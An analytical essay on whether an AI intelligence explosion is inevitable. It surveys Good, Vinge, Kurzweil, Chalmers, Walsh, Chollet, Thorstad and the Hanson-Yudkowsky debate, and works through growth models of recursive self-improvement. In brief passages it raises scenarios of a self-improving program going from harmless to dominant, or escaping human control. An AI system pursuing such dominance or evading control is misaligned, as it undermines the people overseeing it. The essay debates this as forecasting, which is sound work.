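# Is the technological Singularity inevitable or self-limiting? The case for incremental progress in AI

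## What the Singularity claim says and what would limit it

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point after which machine-driven technological change becomes too fast or too strange for people to predict or follow. Most versions of the idea involve an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, which design better ones in turn, until their capability far exceeds that of the people who started the process. Critics answer that progress in artificial intelligence (AI) depends on many researchers, a great deal of hardware and working institutions, that discoveries get harder to make, and that exponential trends end. They expect AI to advance incrementally, through many separate steps, without an intelligence explosion.

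### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The term "Singularity" comes from Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann, titled *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Ulam recalled a conversation with him about technology that kept accelerating and seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops having a finite value, as 1/x does at x = 0. Ulam is paraphrasing a conversation he does not date, and he does not mention intelligent machines in that sentence. Just before it, he reports von Neumann's worry that humanity might one day lose interest in science altogether.

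The idea of machines that design better machines came from the British mathematician Irving John Good. *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) said that once a machine was good enough, people could have it design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. Good (1962) sketched a route with rough costs. Engineers would start with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the expense, they could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and for a small percentage more, a baby Newton. They would then educate the baby Newton, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine.

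The most widely quoted version of the claim comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design even better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

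Good's premises support the conclusion that the machine could design a better one, but not that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. They don't specify how much better the new machine would be, how long the work would take, or what resources it would use. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 1% better, and the successor needs ten years and a bigger factory to improve on itself by another 0.5%. Good's premises would still be true, but there would be no intelligence explosion. Much of the later dispute is about these quantities.

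Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied von Neumann's word "singularity" to the arrival of machines like the one Good described. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential. He thought it might arise in computers, in large networks, through close links between people and computers, or through biology. He expected a sharp break by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while humans can run "what if" simulations in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations much faster than humans would open a similar gap. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

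The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea and put firm dates on it. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) describes a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He is more optimistic than Vinge because he expects people to merge with their technology and so keep up with it. In his questions and answers on the book, Kurzweil explains that nonbiological intelligence will gain access to its own design and improve itself in ever faster cycles, until unenhanced humans can no longer follow. He expected human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity in 2045, and derived both dates from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, his account of exponential trends in information technology. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) repeats both dates and ties 2029 to the Turing test, which a machine passes if its side of a text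 conversation is indistinguishable from a person's.

It is less clear what is supposed to happen in 2045. Kurzweil chose the year because he predicted that the machine intelligence created then would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, argues that a factor of a billion doesn't mark any particular event, and that the changes Kurzweil expects in the early 2030s should already count as a profound disruption.

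The term "Singularity" is still vague. In August 2026 The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, believed the singularity had arrived. Elon Musk had said so a few weeks earlier, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had placed humanity only in its "foothills". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that none of them had defined the term. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the Singularity to the edge of a black hole, which a traveller can cross without noticing any change. That may be right, but it makes the claim very hard to test, because even a year with no visible change would be consistent with it.

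### Possible, near, unpreventable

The view that the Singularity is coming and nobody can stop it combines three claims: that a runaway is possible, that it is near, and that people cannot prevent it. The second claim depends on the first, but the claims are otherwise independent, and most people who have written on the subject accept some and reject others.

Vinge, the best-known believer in inevitability, claimed only that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". His reason was competition between states and companies. He also described a world in which it could not happen. Single neurons might compute far more than most experts assumed, in which case the hardware of 1992 could be as much as ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. Engineers would then fail to automate the design of increasingly complex chips, and hardware performance would level off in the early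 2000s. People would have very powerful machines but no way to improve them further. Vinge thought this would probably look like a golden age, and that it would also be an end of progress.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh disagrees with him about the possibility of a runaway. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) predicts superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but still finds runaway growth improbable. People might have to program much of that superhuman ability themselves, painfully. In Walsh's view, then, evidence that machines will become cleverer than any human does not establish that a Singularity will follow.

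The Singularity Institute, which analysed the risks of advanced AI, took nearly the opposite position. It expected an intelligence explosion but declined to date it. It suspected that AI needed new insights in software, which Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) would not supply. It also denied that the outcome was settled in advance, since trying to intervene would then be pointless. Muehlhauser (2012), writing with Anna Salamon, argued that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that there is a good chance an explosion follows, and that the result could be disastrous or enormously good depending on whether people control it. Good's proviso about a docile machine also concerns controlling an explosion, which is a separate matter from preventing one.

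Marcus thinks the Singularity is neither near nor inevitable. He doubts that there will ever be a single moment that later generations call the singularity, and he rules it out for this decade. The Week also quotes him as saying that people can "perfectly well" shut AI off and that greed is the main reason they do not. His point about greed partly supports Vinge, because being able to shut AI off does not help much if nobody in a position to do so wants to.

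### Three shapes of growth

Arguments about the Singularity are usually arguments about the shape of a curve, and the word "exponential" gets used for several different shapes.

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same proportion in every period. The equation is dx/dt = rx, where r is constant, so the doubling time never changes. Kurzweil illustrates this with lily pads that double in number every few days. The lake's owner sees that they cover less than 1% of the water and goes on holiday. He returns to find the lake covered and the fish dead, because seven doublings multiply the pads by 128.

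Growth is faster than exponential when the proportional rate itself rises. In the mild form, which Kurzweil calls "double" exponential growth, the exponent grows exponentially. The sequence 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 is an example. It grows very quickly but has a finite value at every date. Hyperbolic growth is more extreme. Walsh uses the function 1/(1−t), which starts at 1 when t = 0 and reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 4 at t = 0.75 and 8 at t = 0.875. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings occur before t = 1, where the function has no finite value. The exponential function 2^t, by comparison, only reaches 2 at t = 1. In the strict mathematical sense, an intelligence explosion means growth without limit in finite time, as in Walsh's function.

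Walsh objects that many believers argue only for exponential growth, which contains no mathematical singularity. Kurzweil concedes this. He wrote in 2005 that growth rates would stay finite, and in 2024 that "singularity" was a metaphor for people's inability to comprehend such a radical change. A hyperbolic model does predict an infinite value at a critical date, but no physical quantity can reach infinity. The model must therefore fail before that date, and the practical question is how much growth occurs first.

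Logistic growth follows an S-shaped curve given by dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K), where K is the ceiling. While x is small compared with K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As x approaches K, that term shrinks towards zero and growth slows to a stop. For example, a quantity that starts at 1, doubles with every step at first, and has a ceiling of 1,000 will reach 1,000/(1 + 999/2^n) after n steps.

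| Steps | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

After five steps the two curves differ by about 3%, which ordinary measurement error would hide. A ceiling of a million would fit those early points just as well. Early data therefore cannot show whether there is a ceiling or how high it is. This is a problem for anyone who extends a trend line to 2045, and equally for critics who say that all exponentials end, which is very likely true but does not establish when this one will.

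In Kurzweil's parable of the lake, the lily pads stop spreading when they reach the shore. Their growth is therefore S-shaped, but the fish still die. A limit on machine intelligence is likewise reassuring only if it is low enough. Walsh sees no reason to suppose that human intelligence is close to the maximum, and little reason to suppose that the maximum is far above it.

Unlike transistor counts and prices, intelligence has no standard unit. Walsh points out that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so whether intelligence grows exponentially depends entirely on how one measures it. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, whom The Week also quotes, go further and deny that human and machine intelligence lie on a single scale.

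### When machines help to build machines

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help develop their own successors. It covers everything from a program that helps a human researcher write code to a system that replaces the researcher. The weak end of that range is unremarkable, and even the strong end does not guarantee runaway growth. In Walsh's counterexample, each generation of a system improves by half as much as the previous one did, so its ability goes from 1 to 1.5, then 1.75, then 1.875. The system can improve itself forever without reaching 2. In the hyperbolic curve, by contrast, ability keeps doubling while the waiting times halve. Whether a feedback loop explodes therefore depends on how both the gains and the waiting times change from one generation to the next.

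Walsh's system is an extreme case of self-limiting progress. Such progress slows unless people add ever more effort, because each gain makes the next one harder or runs into some scarce input. There have been many milder cases in history. *Fund UberTool?* imagines a company that spends millions on a set of tools that improve one another, and observes that such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. By its count, no more than three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. That record makes it unlikely, though not impossible, that any particular candidate will do so.

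AI development draws on compute and algorithmic efficiency, which are easy to confuse. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train AI models, run them or carry out experiments. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a given level of capability requires, so it doubles if a new training method reaches last year's performance with half the compute. A company can buy compute, but people or AI systems have to discover more efficient methods. People who hope for a purely software-driven explosion are counting on AI systems to make those discoveries.

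Self-sustaining acceleration is a stronger condition than recursive self-improvement. It means that AI progress keeps speeding up even after outside inputs, such as human labour and computing hardware, stop growing. The natural test would be to hold the number of researchers and chips fixed and see whether progress still speeds up, but no company is likely to do this. While both inputs keep growing, faster progress may come from AI systems improving AI or from the additional researchers and chips.

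Incremental progress can still be fast. If a long series of separate improvements doubles a technology's performance every year, the technology is about a thousand times better after ten years, even though the doubling time never shortened and there was no runaway. According to The Week, the technology executive Robert J. Szczerba takes roughly this view of AI in 2026. He sees it advancing unusually fast, with no evidence of a runaway cycle beyond human control. The difference between fast incremental progress and a runaway may not matter much to someone whose job disappears in year six, but it is central to whether the process will keep accelerating without more people and more chips.

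The three claims call for different kinds of evidence. Growth theory, estimates of how quickly research gets harder, and experiments in which AI systems do AI research can help show whether a runaway is possible. So can brain research, which gives some idea of how hard intelligence is to understand and reproduce. The evidence on whether a runaway is near includes the supply of chips, electricity and money, AI companies' measurements of their own work, and the record of earlier forecasts. Whether anyone can prevent a runaway depends on how firms and governments behave, and the evidence for that is how quickly they adopt new technology and how often they have chosen not to build something they could have built.

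## Arguments about intelligence, researchers and institutions

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers reformulated Good's argument for an intelligence explosion as a series of premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise fails.

### Chalmers's chain of premises

In Chalmers's usage, AI means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

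1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++. His time limits are generous, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. He also qualifies every step with "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to build intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of energy or money, or a decision not to go ahead. He therefore claims that a runaway would happen if nothing prevented it, and leaves open whether something will. He thought the most likely obstacle was unwillingness or deliberate prevention. But when he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would not intervene, because a foreign power might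 then get there first.

The case for human-level AI rests mainly on brain emulation. Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, that engineers will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close enough simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. He also argues that if blind evolution could produce intelligence, people who plan ahead should be able to produce it faster. In his reply to 26 commentaries, which is also titled *The Singularity*, he gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role, partly because of a selection effect. Even if intelligence almost never evolves, any beings who wonder about it will find that it evolved on their planet.

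To get from AI to AI+, Chalmers assumes that people will build AI by a method they can extend. Biological reproduction regularly produces human-level intelligence, but doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Similarly, making a brain emulation more accurate only brings it closer to the original brain. Programs and learning algorithms, however, can nearly always be improved.

The step from AI+ to AI++ restates Good's argument in a form that one can check. The first machine that is more intelligent than its makers, by some ratio, can build a machine that is more intelligent than itself by at least the same ratio, that machine can do the same, and so on. This works only if every gain in intelligence brings at least an equal proportional gain in the ability to design intelligence, an assumption Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis.

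If the first machine is 10% more intelligent than its designers, and each later generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the 49th generation is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the designers. Chalmers also considers gains that shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. In that case the machines never become more than about 21% more intelligent than the designers. Both series begin with the same machine, so seeing that machine alone would not show which series it belonged to.

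Chalmers offers little evidence that gains stay proportional. He suggests that a small difference in design ability allowed Alan Turing to design a computer when an average person could design nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single case from the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it cannot show that gains stay proportional through many rounds. The example also substitutes design ability for intelligence, although many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still could not have designed a computer. Both objections seem right, and the Turing example therefore seems to provide almost no evidence for the thesis. They leave the thesis unproven but do not show that it is false.

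Chalmers answers the complaint about intelligence and design ability with another version of the argument, which doesn't rely on intelligence. It requires a self-amplifying capacity, meaning that a system with more of it can build systems with proportionately more still. Programming ability might be one. It also requires a link between that capacity and something people care about, such as the ability to do science. This version avoids the old dispute about whether intelligence is one thing, but it still depends on the proportionality thesis and could fail in a new way, because programming ability might explode while the capacities people care about hardly improve.

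In his reply to commentators, Chalmers called the proportionality thesis the key issue and was mildly disappointed that none of them had concentrated on it. He also repeated a parody suggested by a teacher in a Berkeley audience, which defines a superteacher as someone trained to surpass every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is part of teaching, a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Nobody believes this, presumably because a teacher who is 10% better does not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and because human brains can learn only so much. A believer in the intelligence explosion has to explain why designing machines is different. There may well be a reason, since a designer can change a machine's hardware while a teacher has to work with the brains pupils already have, but Good's wording alone does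 not provide one.

### Inventors and civilizations

The superteacher is one person, and Chalmers's chain also reads as if one machine designs the next. Several critics say invention has never worked that way.

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, argued against an intelligence explosion in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. In a passage quoted by Mind Matters (2018), he observes that none of the billions of human brains that have existed has designed an intelligence, so a single human evidently cannot do it in one lifetime. In his own summary, reproduced in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he says that most human intelligence sits outside the brain, in tools, culture and other people, and that people are currently limited by their environment. If so, a better brain would not help much. In AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, he accepts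 that recursive self-improvement is real but expects it to stop short of an explosion, because no system exists in isolation, and when one part improves, another becomes the bottleneck.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang reached a similar view in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021). He starts with St Anselm's ontological argument, which holds that God is by definition the greatest imaginable being, that a God who exists is greater than one who does not, and that God therefore exists. Critics say this argument defines God into existence, and Chiang thinks Good's ultraintelligent machine is defined into existence in much the same way. He argues that recursive self-improvement does happen, but in human civilization as a whole and never in an individual. *Until Its Time Comes* repeats this claim and mostly accepts it.

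The comparison with Anselm is fair to Good's wording but less fair to Chalmers, because a definition can't settle whether gains in intelligence stay proportional in the real world. The claim about civilization is the better argument. It explains why very clever people do not make themselves cleverer without limit, and it fits how AI research works, since thousands of specialists use one another's code, chips and results.

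The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). It argued that the word "individual" adds nothing to his description of the theory, because a hundred agents that behave coherently towards a goal have the same practical consequences as one. In a related argument, Chalmers says that if intelligence requires a body and a culture, engineers can give machines robotic bodies and surround them with other intelligent machines.

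The ease of copying AI systems strengthens this reply. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on limits to machine intelligence, notes that producing a world-champion Go player requires choosing from millions of children and training for more than 15 years, while a second copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, needs only another computer. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* estimates that a leading company devoting twice the computing power then used for ChatGPT to human-level AI researchers might run about 140,000 of them. Because they would work around the clock without distraction, they might do the work of roughly a million people. These numbers are very rough and date from when ChatGPT had about 100 million users, but even a tenth of that workforce would outnumber any research group in history.

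The essay nevertheless gives reasons to doubt an explosion, and they are close to Chollet's. Researchers have to test their ideas, and testing new AI models takes computing power, which does not grow just because there are more researchers. Having AI do half of the tasks in AI research would be roughly like doubling the staff, and having it do 90% would be like multiplying the staff by ten, but researchers would still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments. A million copies of one system would also share the same blind spots, unlike a million people.

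The collective argument works well against a lone genius machine, but not against a large population of machines with tools, a division of labour and a shared record of results, because that population is a civilization in the sense that Chollet and Chiang require. They can still argue that it would meet external bottlenecks.

### Walsh's six arguments

Walsh gives six arguments against a runaway.

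Walsh begins with speed. Believers in the Singularity often argue from the fact that machines already think faster than people in some respects. Chalmers quotes a 1996 calculation by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-founded the Singularity Institute. In it, computing speed doubles after every two years of work. If machines do the work, each doubling halves the time to the next, which gives hyperbolic growth with a critical date four years away. Walsh replies, with an example adapted from Vinge, that a dog which thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. That is true, but it applies only to abilities the slow version lacks. A human-level researcher already has the relevant ability, and Chalmers asks the reader to imagine a being that does in one second what the Manhattan Project did in five years. Such a being could far outpace everyone else without being any cleverer than the project's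 physicists. The weak point in Yudkowsky's calculation is the assumption that new chips require only thinking, when they also require factories.

Walsh next objects to treating human intelligence as a tipping point. He argues that Copernicus and Darwin taught people that they are not special, and that it is unclear whether the machine has to surpass an average person or the cleverest one who ever lived. But human level matters because humans build the machines, and a system that matches its builders can join them in that work. Walsh is more convincing when he says that believers in the singularity assume what they need to prove. People may be clever enough to build a superhuman machine that is still not clever enough to start runaway self-improvement.

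Walsh considers the distinction between doing a task and improving at it one of the strongest arguments against the Singularity. Chalmers had written that people would probably soon improve the learning algorithm behind a human-level AI. Walsh asks why this should be likely, since progress in such algorithms had been neither fast nor easy. Engineers used deep learning to train systems to recognize speech, but people, not those systems, then improved deep learning. Humans also find it much easier to learn a task than to learn how to learn. These points are evidence against the assumption that a generally intelligent machine could improve itself. They are much weaker evidence about a machine whose task is AI research, because doing that task means improving systems like itself. Walsh was also describing the systems of 2016. AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, so experiments can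 test his claim directly.

He argues that intelligence might have a limit, just as nothing can travel faster than light. Complex systems may also have limits of their own, such as Dunbar's number, which caps human social groups at between 100 and 250 stable relationships. Chalmers agrees that physics imposes limits but thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to them. Neither has a way to determine where a limit on intelligence would be.

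The argument from computational complexity seems more exact. For some problems, the computing time needed grows so steeply with the size of the problem that even exponentially faster machines soon get stuck, and no machine can solve the undecidable ones. *Complexity no Bar to AI* replies that these results mostly concern exact answers in the worst case. For example, the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is a standard hard problem, yet programs have solved a case with 85,900 cities exactly and found a route through 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. Walsh anticipates this reply and says that shortcuts have limits too. He is probably right, but the same mathematical limits apply to humans, so they do not show that machines must stay near the human level.

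A small advantage may also matter a great deal. The essay compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of about 2882 with the 3358 of a leading program in 2016. Chess is equally hard for both, but the rating formula gives the program an expected score of about 94% against him.

The remaining argument is that returns may diminish. Walsh's example of a machine whose gains keep halving shows what could happen, and he adds that AI systems had in practice tended to improve quickly at first and then with great difficulty. Intelligence may also become harder to study, which Allen and Greaves call the complexity brake. Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle within the structure of intelligence, but suspects that a 10% gain would lead to a gain of more than 10% in the next generation. Walsh and Chalmers have opposite intuitions, and deciding between them requires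 some way to calculate the returns, which other critics have tried to provide.

### When each step is harder than the last

Five years before his essay on civilization, Chollet wrote *The Singularity is not coming* (2012). It starts from his impression that progress in any field he knew was roughly linear, even though the number of scientists and the power of their computers had grown exponentially. Physics, for example, did not become fifty times better between 1940 and 1990.

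To explain this, he simulated a scientific field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and a random required effort, both between 0 and 100. One after another, researchers spent up to 100 points of effort each on the remaining discoveries that gave the greatest total impact. Over 100 trials, the first researcher achieved an average impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet concluded that science gets exponentially harder. He then modelled an AI whose discoveries speed up its later work while the impact of each new discovery falls exponentially. Its progress may look exponential early on, but it eventually slows towards zero. With exponentially growing resources, it might make linear progress.

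Chollet's numbers do not support his claim that each researcher's impact declines exponentially. The second researcher achieves 61% less than the first, but the third achieves only 21% less than the second, and an exponential decline would have the same percentage drop each time. With discoveries distributed this way, total impact grows roughly as the square root of total effort until the pool begins to run out. If the first researcher's impact is 801, a square-root rule predicts 332 and 255 for the next two, which is close to what he found. Under that rule, quadrupling the effort doubles the impact, so exponentially growing effort still produces exponential progress at half the growth rate. The AI in his model stagnates because he assumes a steeper decline than the simulation justifies, although any finite pool of discoveries does eventually run out. Chollet himself asked readers to treat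 the model as "something you've read on a random blog", and it should carry little weight.

The writer Ramez Naam made a simpler calculation in two 2014 blog posts, which *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes at length. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, and a human team with an ability of 1 can handle a design of difficulty 1, then an AI twice as capable as the whole team can handle a difficulty of 2. The mind it designs has an intelligence of √2, or about 1.41, which is only about 70% of the AI's own level. Naam concludes that self-improvement has no escape velocity.

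Naam's result depends on giving the AI no more time or computing power than its makers had, so its only advantage is greater intelligence. His starting point is also a problem, since a team that can only handle a difficulty of 1 could not have built an AI of intelligence 2, because that design has a difficulty of 4.

Naam's second post begins more sensibly, with a designer of intelligence 1 who can create a mind of intelligence 2. This AI has twice the designer's ability, so it can cope with a difficulty of 8 and create a successor of intelligence √8, or 2.83, which is 41% higher than its own. Repeating the calculation gives the following series.

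| Generation | Difficulty grows in proportion to intelligence | Difficulty grows with the square of intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Human team | 1 | 1 |
| First AI | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 4 | 2.83 |
| Third | 8 | 3.36 |
| Fourth | 16 | 3.67 |
| Eventual limit | none | 4 |

On a fixed budget, the square law therefore still rules out runaway growth, but successors' ability now levels off at four times that of the team that started the process, rather than declining. *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out that a machine able to design only something worse than itself would copy itself instead, and that growth need not continue forever for machines to surpass humans.

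The essay's main objection is to the fixed budget, because a capable machine could obtain more computers. It could also work for longer. In Naam's second set-up, an AI that worked for twice as long as the human team could design a successor twice as intelligent as itself, and that successor would need four times as long as the team to double intelligence again. Since each doubling takes twice as long as the last, intelligence grows in a straight line. Naam's square law therefore leads to steady incremental progress if the machines can work for longer. Whether extra computers could make progress faster than this depends on how quickly the supply of computers grows.

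### Who has to prove what

Thorstad makes the most systematic case against the singularity hypothesis. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes the claim that the intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond the human level.

He argues that believers have not adequately supported their claim by showing that very fast growth is possible, or that nothing has ruled it out. A claim that is implausible at the outset needs strong evidence, and people should give it a low probability until it has some. As a warning, he cites a 1960 model in which human population would become infinite by 2026 if it kept growing hyperbolically. It is now 2026 and this has not happened, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would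 level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad then gives reasons to expect a slowdown. Good ideas become harder to find as the easy ones are used up. He insists that this difficulty comes from the supply of ideas, so machine researchers would face it too. He also points to bottlenecks. If engineers made the steps that take nine-tenths of a program's running time instantaneous, the program would still run only ten times faster. Chips and power stations take time to build, and physical laws constrain what they can do. He also argues that exponential growth in computing has produced at best linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

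The last argument is weaker than it looks because its conclusion depends on the scale used. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so every extra 400 points multiplies the odds in a player's favour by ten, and a linear rise in ratings means exponential growth in the odds of winning. Thorstad invites believers to propose a measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially, and they could propose those odds. He could fairly object that the odds of winning at chess are not a measure of intelligence, but the same objection applies to ratings.

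The pond argument, that ideas get harder to find, is better but incomplete. Harder ideas slow research down only if effort does not grow fast enough to compensate, and a population of machine researchers would greatly increase effort. Thorstad replies that even a small rate of decline in research productivity becomes large over many rounds of self-improvement. A small rate of increase in effort also compounds, so the outcome depends on how the two rates compare.

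Thorstad's criticism is most effective against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that the final rise would probably take between minutes and years. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. The model requires improvement to get easier as the machine gets more intelligent. Bostrom supports this with the past growth of computing, which he treats as the product of roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort behind chips rose enormously, which suggests that improvement gets harder. Bostrom also suggests that a single clever software insight might be enough, but Thorstad says this restates the hope that an explosion will happen.

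Chalmers is a less suitable target. He allows centuries, assumes there are no defeaters, and claims only that his case deserves to be taken seriously. He also divides the burden of proof differently, asking opponents to say exactly which obstacle will stop the process and proponents to show that none will. This seems fairer, since "progress in AI will slow down before it matters" is also a forecast and needs support. Thorstad is right, however, that more specific and dramatic predictions need more support, and the prediction of a runaway within months needs a great deal.

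### Many small innovations or a few large insights

Bostrom suggests that a single insight could lead to superintelligence. If so, much of the argument about civilizations and bottlenecks would lose its force. The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. Hanson's posts included *Fund UberTool?*, the parable of the company with the self-improving tools.

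Hanson held that most innovation consists of many small improvements. Firms copy or buy each other's improvements, so none stays far ahead for long. He thought a capable AI would need a huge stock of particular knowledge as well as a clever design, and that this knowledge would accumulate across the whole economy. Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights into how intelligence works to matter much more than small improvements. He thought a program that could apply such insights to its own code might go from harmless to dominant before anyone else caught up.

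Yudkowsky's favourite evidence was human evolution. Human brains are larger than those of chimpanzees but built on much the same plan, yet humans have achieved vastly more. *Complexity no Bar to AI* makes a similar point with counts of neurons. A human has about 86 billion, 113 times as many as a cat, and although each additional neuron probably added less than the one before, humans were able to reach the moon. Hanson instead thought that what set humans apart was culture, the ability to copy and keep one another's discoveries, which belongs to groups rather than individuals. Chollet and Chiang would agree with him. Because brains and culture developed together, comparing humans with chimpanzees cannot separate their effects.

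The history of AI also leaves the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky unresolved. Walsh reports that the advances in deep learning up to 2016 came largely from bigger data sets and networks. This fits Hanson's view, but it also fits Yudkowsky's, because the discovery that one general method keeps improving when engineers enlarge it is itself a large insight.

Hanson later raised a different objection, this time to Chalmers, whose conclusion he considered too weak to matter. He argued that IQ scores had been rising by about three points a decade and culture was also developing, so superintelligence would arrive anyway if people waited long enough. Chalmers answered that 300 years at that rate would add 90 points, far less than the difference in intelligence between a mouse and a human.

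Hanson's dispute with Yudkowsky is mostly about whether a runaway would happen within one project or across the whole economy. Even if Hanson is right that progress consists of thousands of small steps, machines could take small steps too, and with enough machines, growth might speed up across the economy without any single project getting far ahead of the others. Hanson thought that machine intelligence could greatly accelerate economic growth. His argument gives reason to doubt that one laboratory would take over the world in a week, but it has little bearing on whether AI progress as a whole could become self-sustaining.

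In chess, additional computing power brings diminishing returns. According to a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), if machine design is like chess in this way, machine intelligence would grow barely faster than linearly, even if every machine designed a better one. This is another way Good's premises could be true without an explosion. The post describes the resemblance as very plausible, but adds that nobody can know for sure. Finding out requires measuring how much improvement a given increase in research effort produces.

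## Growth models of self-improvement

Many recent models of self-improving AI start from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 as part of a theory of economic growth. It describes how research effort turns into better technology. In his account, each discovery made the next one harder to find, but technology still improved exponentially because the population grew exponentially. AI could change this, because copies of an AI researcher could multiply far faster than people do.

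### The Jones model

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes the model as

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

For AI, A is algorithmic efficiency and dA/dt is its rate of increase. L is research labour, and the constant δ (delta) represents the productivity of each researcher. The two exponents determine how the model behaves.

λ (lambda) is the return to present effort. If a lab doubles its research staff, it makes progress 2^λ times as fast. Ord assumes that λ is at most 1, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. At λ = 0.7, twice the staff makes progress only 62% faster.

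β (beta) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the proportional growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

If β = 1 and the staff never grows, every doubling of A halves the growth rate, so progress is linear, as in Naam's square law.

For efficiency (A) to grow at a steady rate, a lab has to increase its staff (L) so that L^λ rises as fast as A^β. Efficiency then grows λ/β times as fast as the staff. This ratio, called the returns to research, is the percentage by which a technology improves when research effort grows by 1%. With returns of 0.7, a lab whose staff grows by 10% a year improves efficiency by about 7% a year.

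### When AI supplies the labour

Now suppose AI systems do the research as well as people do. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so L = K · A, where K is the computing power that the lab uses to run AI researchers. Ord traces this step back to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Putting K · A in place of L gives

(dA/dt)/A = δ · K^λ · A^(λ−β)

With K fixed, A is the only quantity on the right that changes. As A rises, progress accelerates only if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if the returns to research exceed 1. If λ is smaller than β, the growth rate falls.

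When β = 1 and λ = 0.7, the growth rate is proportional to A^(−0.3), so each doubling takes 2^0.3, or about 1.23, times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a year, a thousandfold improvement takes about 30 years. If λ is 1.3 instead, each doubling takes about 0.81 times as long as the last, and the same improvement takes about 4.7 years. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into about 5.3 years, which is an intelligence explosion in the strict sense.

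A λ of 1.3 exceeds Ord's upper limit of 1. But the pattern of doubling times depends only on the difference between λ and β, so λ = 0.9 with β = 0.6 gives exactly the same series.

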